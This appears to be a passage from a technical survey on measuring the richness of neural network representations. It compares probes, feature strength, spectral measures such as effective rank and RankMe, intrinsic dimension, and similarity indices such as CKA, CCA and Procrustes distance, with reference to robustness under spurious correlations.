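When colour and shape both predicted the training label perfectly, probes recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When the pair was shape and texture, probes recovered shape better. These rankings were the same in AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the same as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training. This supports Zhang and Bottou's suggestion that training does not preserve features it can do without, although it did not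 always erase them, since in many cases probes could still partly recover the less decodable feature.

A further experiment tested whether a feature survives better when it tracks the label more closely. One feature always predicted the label, and a second matched the label with a probability that ranged from 10% (no correlation, because there were ten values) to 90%. The second feature's decodability hardly changed with the correlation and stayed at or below the untrained level, except at 90%, where it rose slightly above it.

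The most worrying result for robustness comes from a small network with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half carried a hard one, the exclusive-or of two inputs (true if exactly one of them is on). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes with four times as much data did little better. Probes could still decode single inputs from the hard half at around 80%, so the representation kept some information about those inputs but not their exclusive-or. If the hard feature were the core one, a new linear head could not recover it.

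This network trained on only 256 examples, and its hard feature was hard by design. Kirichenko and colleagues' refitted heads on Waterbirds, a more realistic task, are in effect probes for the core feature. The synthetic experiments establish that a network can lose a predictive feature, and that the features most at risk are the ones that are hard to read before training.

### Strength

A probe predicts the feature from the representation. To measure strength, one runs the regression the other way and predicts the representation from the feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define it as follows. Let z(x) be the representation of input x with the mean subtracted, and f(x) the value of the feature. Find the weights W that minimise the average of ‖z(x) − W f(x)‖² on one set of inputs. Then,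 on another set, compute

R²_f = 1 − E‖z(x) − W f(x)‖² / E‖z(x)‖²

A feature's strength is the share of the representation's total variance that the feature alone can predict. For A on balanced data, the three copies of s have a variance of 1 each and the last coordinate has a variance of 0.01, for a total of 3.01. Knowing c removes only the 0.01, so the strength of c is 0.01/3.01, the 0.3% mentioned earlier. The strength of s is 3/3.01, or 99.7%.

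The formula has the same weakness as a probe when features are correlated in the data. Suppose we measure the strength of c in B, which doesn't contain c, on data where s and c agree 95% of the time. Their correlation is 0.9, so c appears to explain 0.9² = 81% of the variance, while s explains all of it. There is no unique way to divide shared variance between correlated features, so *ICON decomposition* (2026), which ranks concepts by the variance they explain, has to adopt a convention for dividing it. Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem by making their features statistically independent.

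The gap described earlier between an easy and a hard feature comes from their experiments. In the basic one, a four-layer network learned to give two answers at once from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was the parity of four others, that is, whether an odd number of them were on:

f_easy = A
f_hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The network got both features right on new inputs, but the easy feature dominated the variance at the penultimate layer. A plot of the top two principal components (the directions of greatest variance) shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature is not visible. When the experimenters kept only these two directions, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. Anyone who summarised this representation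 by its main directions would conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

Learning order accounts for part of the gap in how much variance the easy and hard features explain. The network normally learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. But even when the network learned the hard feature first, the easy one still explained more variance.

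The rest of the gap has to do with the many ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature. It can build an exclusive-or from different intermediate steps, and each leaves a different pattern in the activations that the final answer alone does not predict. To capture all these patterns, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression with a separate indicator for every combination of the hard feature's inputs. This did not close the gap by itself, but it did when the network also learned the hard feature first. In some cases, the hard feature then came out slightly ahead.

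Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, partly because variance depends on how common a feature is. If a feature shifts the representation by a fixed amount d, the variance is 0.25d² when half of the inputs have the feature and 0.09d² when a tenth do. A feature's strength therefore depends on both the representation and the input distribution, so measurements on the Waterbirds training set and on a balanced set may differ.

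The bias toward easy features is common but not universal. In image networks without residual connections (shortcuts that let a layer's input bypass it), colour was the strongest of three features. In ResNets, which have such connections, shape was the strongest, although they learned colour first. The small networks also slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with both moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, and the common optimiser Adam.

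A weak feature can matter as much to the output as a strong one. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's representations along the direction of one feature at a time. They could flip the answer for either feature on every test input without changing the other answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers need to measure variance and behavioural effect separately.

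Strength does influence what a new classifier learns from the representation. In a final experiment, the easy and hard features were equally predictive of a new task's label. When both were only weakly predictive, new classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. The table for A and B shows the same effect, which suggests when a profile of accuracies is enough. If someone will refit the head on plenty of balanced data, decodability is the relevant quantity. If the head will be trained on correlated data, or the balanced set is small enough to need a heavy penalty, the head may underuse a weak core feature even though a good probe can find it.

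### Unused and unlabelled features

Critics of probing also often object that a network may not rely on an attribute that a probe can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one such network still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.9% for a network trained on equally many ordinary sentences.

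Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. Accuracy for tense was 82.5% with those vectors, but 61.4% in a similar network that started with random ones. Likewise, much of the information in an image classifier can come from earlier training on ImageNet. To measure what training on Waterbirds added, one would have to compare the classifier with the same network just before that training, rather than with an untrained network.

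How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If a probe can read a bird's shape from a representation, it does not follow that the network recognizes birds by their shape. Testing that claim requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) deletes features that only the probe uses and features that the probe shares with the model, and compares the effects on the model's behaviour. When measuring richness, however, we hope to find unused information, because a new head may be able to use it.

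A battery of probes can test only for attributes that someone has labelled, and this limit is harder to get around. The battery gives the same profile for two networks that differ only in an unlabelled attribute. The people who most need a measure of richness are those who don't know which attribute will matter, and a battery is of little help to them.

Inspecting the representation first and labelling whatever stands out would favour the strong features. In *Representation biases*, their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues point out that even the neurons carrying information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one, so examining neurons one at a time would also tend to miss it. They knew to look for the hard feature because they had chosen both features themselves. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted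 numbers without decrypting them. Someone inspecting the intermediate values without the key would see no sign of the underlying numbers.

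## Effective rank and other spectral measures

Spectral measures need no labels and, unlike a battery of probes, don't require anyone to guess beforehand which attributes will matter. They use the singular values of a matrix of representations, or the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, to count the directions in which the vectors spread out. A network whose vectors all lie close to one line scores about 1, and one whose vectors spread equally in 2,048 directions scores 2,048. However, these measures give a direction of pure noise the same weight as an equally strong direction that carries the core feature.

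### Four ways to measure a spectrum

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This is a poor measure for real activations, because rounding errors alone make nearly all singular values nonzero. Numerical rank counts only those above a threshold. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) compares one common version with smoother scores. In this version, the threshold is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times about 10⁻⁷. For 25,600 vectors with 2,048 entries, that comes to 0.26% of the largest singular value. If a direction's singular value falls from 0.3% to 0.2% of the largest, the numerical rank drops by one.

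Effective rank avoids the threshold. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it for signal processing, where engineers adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank takes only whole values, so gradient methods cannot minimise it. The new measure divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … )

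effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Del Giudice (2020) interprets such scores as the number of orthogonal directions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual variables.

The participation ratio is a similar count based on the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix:

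participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the ordinary rank by one, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. They also cite earlier work showing that if the ratio is 10, for example, the ten largest eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

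The eigenvalue decay exponent, α, measures how quickly the eigenvalues decrease. To estimate it, one sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fits a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth, so a smaller exponent means a more even spread. The exponent is hard to interpret if the eigenvalues don't follow a power law.

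Roy and Vetterli's formula works on any matrix, which has led to two different scores with the same name. Some researchers apply it to the matrix of representations and others to the covariance matrix. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the representation matrix, so the second version gives weak directions less weight. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues again and gives weak directions even less weight. The table gives the counts for the three small representations from earlier, A = (s, s, s, 0.1c), B = (s, s, s) and C = (s, n₁, …, n₆₃), on balanced data. The fourth row is a representation with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others.

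| Representation | Numerical rank | Effective rank (singular values) | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| One strong direction, 99 weak ones | 100 | 88 | 20 | 3.9 |

The scores in the last row range from 3.9 to 100 for the same representation. A reader who finds a "dimension" of 4 in one paper and 88 in another should therefore check the formulas before concluding that the networks differ. From here on, effective rank means the version computed from singular values unless stated otherwise.

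### A low rank with the core feature and a high rank without it

A has singular values in the proportion √3 to 0.1, which gives shares of 94.5% and 5.5% and an effective rank of 1.24. It still contains the core feature c, whereas C has 64 equal singular values and no information about c. Choosing between them by higher effective rank would therefore select the wrong representation for refitting the head to recognise birds. The small difference between A and B isn't evidence that A contains c either, since (s, s, s, 0.1n₁) has exactly the same eigenvalues as A.

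*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for networks that learn by matching different views of the same text. In the paper's construction, each view contains the full text plus a vector of random numbers that both views share, and the network outputs only the random numbers. The outputs for the two views match perfectly and spread equally in every direction, but they contain no information about the text.

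Two networks were trained to read corrupted text. The first learned to match the internal vectors of the clean text, and the second also learned to predict the clean text's characters. Averaged over positions, the two networks' vectors had nearly the same effective rank. But when the position-by-position vectors were used to match heavily corrupted sentences to their clean originals, the first network succeeded 13.5% of the time and the second 98.8%.

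Rescaling some directions of a representation can also change its effective rank without changing which features a linear probe can decode. Suppose we multiply every representation z by an invertible matrix M to get z′ = Mz. For any probe with weights w on z, the weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw on z′ give the same output, because w′ · z′ = w · z. The two representations therefore support the same linear predictions. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating the vectors or rescaling all of them by one factor leaves effective rank unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others generally changes it.

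Two such stretches reverse the order of A and C by effective rank. Multiplying the last coordinate of A by 17.3 makes its two singular values equal and raises its effective rank from 1.24 to 2. Multiplying the noise coordinates of C by 0.001 lowers its effective rank from 64 to 1.6. An unpenalised probe fitted on the whole distribution still predicts c perfectly from A and not at all from C.

A probe with a penalty on large weights does notice the change. With the same penalty as in the earlier example, its output on balanced data rises from 0.09c for the original A to 0.97c for the stretched one. Santoso and colleagues give the general formula. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction i, θᵢ the weight of the target on that direction once all directions have been scaled to variance 1, and μ the penalty. Then the penalty adds the following to the squared error:

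extra error = μ² Σ θᵢ² / (λᵢ + μ)²

In a worked example with two directions and a penalty of μ = 1, changing the variances from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8) raises the effective rank, computed here from eigenvalues, from 1.38 to 1.96. If the target lies along the second direction, the extra error falls from 0.69 to 0.31. If it lies along the first, the extra error rises from 0.13 to 0.21, because that direction now has less variance. A higher effective rank can therefore reduce or increase the error, depending on the target, and the effect vanishes as the penalty goes to zero.

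An even spread of variance can still be justified when the target is unknown. Santoso and colleagues show that, for a fixed total variance and a target of fixed size, equal variances give the smallest worst-case error. An even spread therefore protects against the worst case when someone has to fit a heavily penalised head on a few hundred balanced images and doesn't know where the core feature lies. This assumes that the representation contains the feature, which can't be determined from the rank. Whitening, which equalises the variances, relies on the same idea.

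### Centring, sample size and layer

Before computing a spectrum, one has to decide whether to subtract the mean vector. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) explains that the first singular value absorbs the mean if it isn't subtracted. Adding 5 to every coordinate of C makes no difference to a probe, which can adjust its constant term, but without centring, it reduces the effective rank from 64 to about 25 and the participation ratio from 64 to 1.08. This can happen in practice because the penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so their mean is far from zero.

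The standard scores process the data differently. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports two of them. RankMe, the best-known use of effective rank in machine learning, uses the raw matrix. The other score centres the data, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and uses squared singular values. For A, whose mean is already zero, RankMe gives 1.24 and the other score gives 1.75, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the weak coordinate as large as the others.

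Sample size matters too. A hundred images cannot span more than a hundred directions, and the scores come out too low well before that limit binds. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximation that holds when all vectors have similar lengths and the numbers involved are large:

1 / estimate ≈ 1 / inputs + 1 / neurons + 1 / true value

The middle term accounts for neuroscientists recording only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so they can drop that term. On a balanced set of 532 Waterbirds images, a true ratio of 64 would then be measured as about 57, and one of 500 as about 258. The shortfall is largest for the most spread-out representations, so small samples make networks look more alike than they are. Chun and colleagues remove most of this bias by leaving out the terms in which the same input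 appears twice. A simpler remedy is to use the same large number of inputs for every network. Garrido and colleagues found 25,600 images sufficient for effective rank.

The choice of layer can change the comparison between networks. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares four networks for brain scans. One kept a high effective rank through most of its layers, while another's effective rank peaked early and then declined. After the networks were fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease, three of the four had their variance concentrated in fewer directions in the middle or later layers.

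A layer's effective rank need not reflect the demands of the task. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) varied the task's rank from 1 to 64 and found a correlation of 0.004 between it and the lowest effective rank observed in each network. The paper attributes the low effective ranks to network depth and activation geometry.

### Intrinsic dimension

All the scores above count directions in flat space. Intrinsic dimension instead counts degrees of freedom, the numbers needed to locate a point on the curve or surface where the data lie. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) illustrate the difference in *IDEST* with a helix, which extends in three directions although one number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any point on it.

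The gap can be much larger. Suppose a network encodes the angle t from which a camera sees an object as the 64 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 32t, sin 32t. If all angles are equally common, these coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 64, the same as for C. The intrinsic dimension is only 1, because t determines every coordinate. (For C it is 63 if the noise is continuous, since s takes only two values.) Even with this single degree of freedom, the representation traces a curve that bends through all 64 dimensions, so a linear probe can recover many different functions of the angle, including fine distinctions that it could not make from cos t and sin t alone.

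Mordacq and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points with the least total length. They take samples of increasing size n and record the length of the tree, which in d dimensions grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). Adding points to a curve hardly lengthens the tree, while on a flat surface the length grows with the square root of n. If m is the slope of log length against log n, the estimate is d = 1/(1 − m). They prefer this method to two popular ones based on distances to nearest neighbours, which failed to find the correct dimension for points spaced evenly along a helix.

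### Dimensional collapse and RankMe

Effective rank became popular in machine learning because of dimensional collapse, a failure in self-supervised learning where a network's output vectors occupy only a small part of the available space. Self-supervised methods train a network on unlabelled images, commonly by giving it two altered versions of one photograph, such as two different crops, and training it to produce similar vectors for them. A network could do this by giving every photograph the same vector, so each method includes something to prevent that. SimCLR pushes the vectors of different photographs apart, and VICReg keeps the variance of each coordinate up and the correlations between coordinates down. Dimensional collapse still often occurs, and it is hard to detect because the training loss doesn't reliably reveal it and accuracy can't be measured without labels.

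Garrido and colleagues argued that the rank of a set of representations should indicate how well a linear classifier will perform on them, because the classifier cannot create directions that its input lacks. If the representations have rank R, the matrix of the classifier's outputs has rank at most R + 1, with the extra one coming from the constant term. The matrix of correct outputs for 1,000 classes has rank 1,000, so a classifier on representations that have collapsed to 50 directions will always have some squared error. It may still classify every example correctly, because it only has to give the right class the highest score.

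The argument has other limits. The benefit levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes, and a two-class task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds, needs only one direction. The theory also concerns training accuracy rather than test accuracy. More directions make any labels, even random ones, easier to fit, so Garrido and colleagues had to check separately that training and test accuracy rose together in their networks.

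RankMe is the effective rank of the training images' vectors, with a tiny constant added to each singular value's share of the total for numerical stability. Garrido and colleagues computed it for 110 networks from five self-supervised methods and compared it with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and ten other datasets, including one of satellite images and one covering 8,142 plant and animal species. The networks were all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Within each method, they differed in settings such as the learning rate, weight decay and the weights of the loss terms.

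Self-supervised networks usually have a few extra layers, called the projector, which people discard after training. RankMe measures rank on the projector's output, but measures accuracy with probes that read the layer before the projector.

Among networks trained with the same method, a higher rank usually went with higher accuracy, on ImageNet and on the other datasets. Choosing settings by the highest RankMe instead of by labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. But some networks with full rank performed badly, and on a dataset of car models the best VICReg network was not the one with the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and that one should compare ranks only between runs of the same method.

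"Out-of-distribution" here means datasets other than ImageNet, with a new probe fitted on each. These tests mostly measure transfer to new classes, and none measures performance when a spurious correlation no longer holds. Later studies of whether rank predicts transfer and worst-group accuracy are broader, and their results are less favourable.

Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, tested the idea on 30 speech models that differed in batch size and in how much of the audio was hidden during training. Effective rank a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of −0.90 with the final error rate on the same kind of English speech, so models with higher effective rank tended to make fewer errors. For Basque the correlation was 0.16, partly because the best and worst models' final error rates differed by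 only 2.8 points, which left little variation to predict. The first and last layers predicted English performance best, although speech recognition draws most on the middle layers.

### Newer comparisons across many networks

RankMe is a poor guide across architectures, if only because a representation with 2,048 entries can reach a higher rank than one with 384. Mordacq and colleagues compared 33 pretrained image models of different designs and sizes, using their spanning-tree estimate of intrinsic dimension, which they call IdEst. Its correlation with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was −0.74, so models with fewer degrees of freedom did better. For effective rank the correlation was 0.49. (Both are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models.)

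The two scores also moved in opposite directions as the self-supervised network DINO trained, with effective rank rising and intrinsic dimension falling as accuracy improved. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that a good representation compresses images onto a surface with few degrees of freedom but spreads that surface over many directions, as in the camera angle example. This interpretation fits the data, but the 33 models also differ in size, training data and objective, and any of these differences could contribute to the correlation.

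IdEst was sometimes a worse guide than RankMe for choosing settings. Among VICReg networks, the one with the highest RankMe reached 69.1% on ImageNet, the best result available, while the one with the lowest intrinsic dimension reached 65.5%. This comparison favours RankMe because VICReg's training objective directly rewards a high effective rank. Among networks trained with I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image, the one selected using IdEst reached 66.4% and the one selected using RankMe reached 61.9%.

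The largest of these comparisons for networks trained with labels is *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026), which covers 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families. Its "effective dimension" is the participation ratio, measured at the output end of the network on 2,000 images. The correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was 0.64 with CIFAR-10 images and 0.50 with ImageNet images. The partial correlations, controlling for the number of parameters, were 0.75 and 0.67, respectively.

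This is substantial evidence that better image classifiers tend to have more spread-out representations, but weaker evidence that the spread makes them better, because only the number of parameters was held constant. The networks also differ in architecture, and the width of the last layer limits how high the participation ratio can be.

Other results in the same paper show the opposite relationship. Among eight language models fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive, the correlation was −0.96. The best model had a participation ratio of 1.27 and the worst had 4.43. One would expect this if a two-class task needs only one direction and a well-trained network discards most of the others.

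Yadav also intervened on three image networks. Adding random noise to the penultimate activations of a ResNet-18 raised its participation ratio from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. Noise lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy by 75.7 points. As in C, the score rose because of directions that contain nothing useful. Keeping only the 16 strongest of the ResNet-18's 512 directions changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. A higher participation ratio cannot be what makes a network accurate, because noise raised the ratio and lowered accuracy, the reverse of the pattern across the 52 classifiers. Yadav nevertheless takes these experiments as proof that geometry causes performance.

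### When training settings drive both rank and performance

Rank and performance can be correlated even if neither affects the other. In a hypothetical example, two language models trained on little text have effective ranks of 40 and 50 and losses of 5.0 and 5.1, while two trained on a lot of text have ranks of 70 and 80 and losses of 4.0 and 4.1. Across all four, the correlation between rank and loss is −0.91, which makes high rank look beneficial. But within each pair, the model with the higher rank has a slightly higher loss. The overall correlation is negative because training on more text both raised the rank and lowered the loss.

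Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, looked for such effects by training 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and amount of training text, largely one at a time. Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which describes the model's weights rather than its activations. This matrix is the model's final layer and, like the head of an image classifier, turns a representation into scores, in this case one for each word or word fragment.

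Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised this rank, but neither consistently improved performance. As the batch size grew, the loss first fell and then rose, while the rank remained high. Weak weight decay produced very low ranks, yet the smallest models performed best with it. Some high-rank models that performed badly had been trained on little text with large batches. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the rank varied from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

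The correlations shrank accordingly once Kulkarni and colleagues took the training settings into account:

| Correlation with loss | Raw | Controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of unembedding matrix, familiar text | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Rank of unembedding matrix, program code | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Rank of final representations, familiar text | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Rank of final representations, program code | 0.83 | 0.12 |

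"Familiar text" here is the kind of text the models trained on, and the program code comes from a different collection. The raw correlations for the representations are positive, which would mean that models with a higher rank did worse. For familiar text, controlling for only model size and the amount of training text reduced that correlation to about zero.

Loss on familiar text predicted loss on program code much better than rank did, and the models fell close to a straight line when one loss was plotted against the other. Loss also takes less extra work to obtain, since developers measure it anyway. However, the shift from familiar text to code is milder than a broken spurious correlation, and average loss can be low even when a model fails on small groups.

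Rank did correlate somewhat with a different kind of robustness, how well a model performs when its weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested this, the models whose unembedding matrices had collapsed most lost the most performance. The smallest models trained with weak weight decay performed well before the reduction in bits but degraded severely after it. Even here, most of the overall correlation between rank and robustness disappeared after controlling for the training settings.

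Controlling for settings could hide a real effect of rank if, for example, a larger batch improved a model by raising its rank. The partial correlations alone can't rule this out. The counterexamples are more convincing because some settings raised the rank without lowering the loss, and some models with low ranks did well.

A score can also predict performance despite confounding. Garrido and colleagues varied settings that directly affect rank, such as the weights in VICReg's loss, and used RankMe to find good values, which worked whether or not rank caused the better performance. The score becomes unreliable when a setting affects rank and performance differently, as batch size did in the language models. This can happen even among runs of the same method, so Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such scores only between models with matched training settings, and alongside tests on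 actual tasks.

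## Similarity between representations

A similarity index compares two networks through the vectors they produce for the same inputs. Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that the networks learned the same features, and a low score as evidence that they learned different ones and that joining them should therefore give a richer representation. They also compare random subsets of one network's neurons to judge redundancy. These inferences are unreliable with CKA, the most popular index, because it gives strong features far more weight than weak ones.

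### Three indices and what they ignore

Let X and Y be the matrices of vectors from two networks, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced to the field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Up to a constant, XᵀY contains the covariance of every coordinate of X with every coordinate of Y. The numerator can also be calculated from pairs of inputs. Take the dot product of every two inputs' vectors in the first network, do the same in the second, multiply the matching results and add them up. CKA is therefore high, close to its maximum of 1, when the two networks largely agree on which inputs are alike.

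Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a common summary is the average of these correlations. Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible. With both matrices scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the squared distance is

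d² = min over rotations and reflections R of ‖XR − Y‖² = 2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

and lies between 0 and 2.

None of the three indices changes when the neurons are reordered, the whole representation is rotated, or every coordinate is multiplied by the same factor. Only CCA also stays the same when some directions are stretched more than others. A linear probe can undo such a stretch by changing its weights, so in principle CCA fits the earlier definition of equivalent information best.

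The small representations from earlier show how much this matters. They are A = (s, s, s, 0.1c), B = (s, s, s) and C = (s, n₁, …, n₆₃), where s is the background, c is the type of bird and the n's are noise. The table gives their scores on balanced data.

| Pair | Same linearly usable information? | CKA | Mean CCA correlation | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no, B lacks c | 0.99999 | 1 | 0.003 |
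| A and (s, s, s, 0.1n₁) | no, the second lacks c | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| A and A with its last coordinate multiplied by 17.3 | yes | 0.71 | 1 | 0.51 |
| C and C with its noise multiplied by 0.001 | yes | 0.125 | 1 | 1.73 |

CKA and Procrustes distance both get the order backwards. By both measures, A is nearly identical to two representations without the core feature, but much less similar to a rescaled copy of itself. CCA gets three of the four pairs right. It misses the difference between A and B because the usual average covers only the smaller representation's directions. B has only one direction, which correlates perfectly with s in A, so c does not affect the score.

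### Why the lost feature hardly affects CKA

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in a form that explains the first row. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and uᵢ and vⱼ the matching eigenvectors, which give the relative positions of the inputs along each principal direction. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

A has eigenvalues in the proportion 3 to 0.01, for the background and the bird, and B has a single eigenvalue of 3. The background directions match perfectly and the bird direction matches nothing in B, so

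CKA(A, B) = (3 × 3) / (√(3² + 0.01²) × 3) = 0.999994

The bird contributes only 0.01² = 0.0001, compared with 9 for the background. Even if the bird were as strong as each copy of the background, it wouldn't be much easier to detect. The CKA of (s, s, s, c) and B is still 0.95, although c then explains a quarter of the variance.

Kornblith and colleagues knew that CKA favours high-variance directions and considered this an advantage. Gradient descent learns fastest along these directions, and networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components. An index that ignores scale gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

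They also object to CCA because its scores are unchanged by invertible linear maps. If a representation has at least as many entries as there are inputs, such a map can generally turn it into any other representation of the same size, so any index unchanged by these maps must give them all the same score. With 532 balanced Waterbirds images and the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50 representation, CCA would normally find perfect correlations between any two networks.

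They also proposed a practical test. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of the first should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the second. Across ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA. On transformers, all the indices did reasonably well. The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that CKA can match layers. But layers differ in many large ways at once, so we can't learn much from this test about whether CKA would detect the loss of one weak feature.

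### Testing the indices against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the indices respond to differences that affect what a network can do. They first deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. A linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had 80% accuracy on the full representation, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original representation exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

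| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original representation. It was the most sensitive index here, but it had the opposite fault. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

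The main benchmark replaces such intuitions with a correlation. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many representations that differ in some respect, such as the random seed or the layer.
2. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as probe accuracy or accuracy on shifted data, and take the representation that scores best on it as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and how far its behaviour falls short.
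4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
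| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image network | accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The HANS row comes closest to testing a broken spurious correlation. The models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. That shortcut gives the wrong answer on the HANS examples in this benchmark. The 100 models performed about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. All three indices tracked these differences to some extent, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary sentences.

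That is a success, but it would be hard to use in practice. The reference was the model with the highest HANS accuracy, so choosing it required the data that the indices were supposed to replace. Someone without such data could compute every distance between the models and still not know which model to measure from, because a distance between two networks doesn't show which is better.

The last three rows are a challenge set that Ding and colleagues left for testing future indices. No index came close to a strong correlation on any of them, and for numerical reasoning the results were indistinguishable from chance at most layers. One possible reason is that accuracy varied less between models here than on HANS. Another is that differences from pretraining and from fine-tuning are hard to account for together.

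Procrustes distance was the most consistent index overall. Ding and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which two representations have the same singular vectors but different singular values. The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the singular values. CKA depends on products of the squared singular values, so the largest ones outweigh the rest, and the CCA distance is zero. But Procrustes distance can also be tiny when a weak core feature is missing, as the example of A and B shows.

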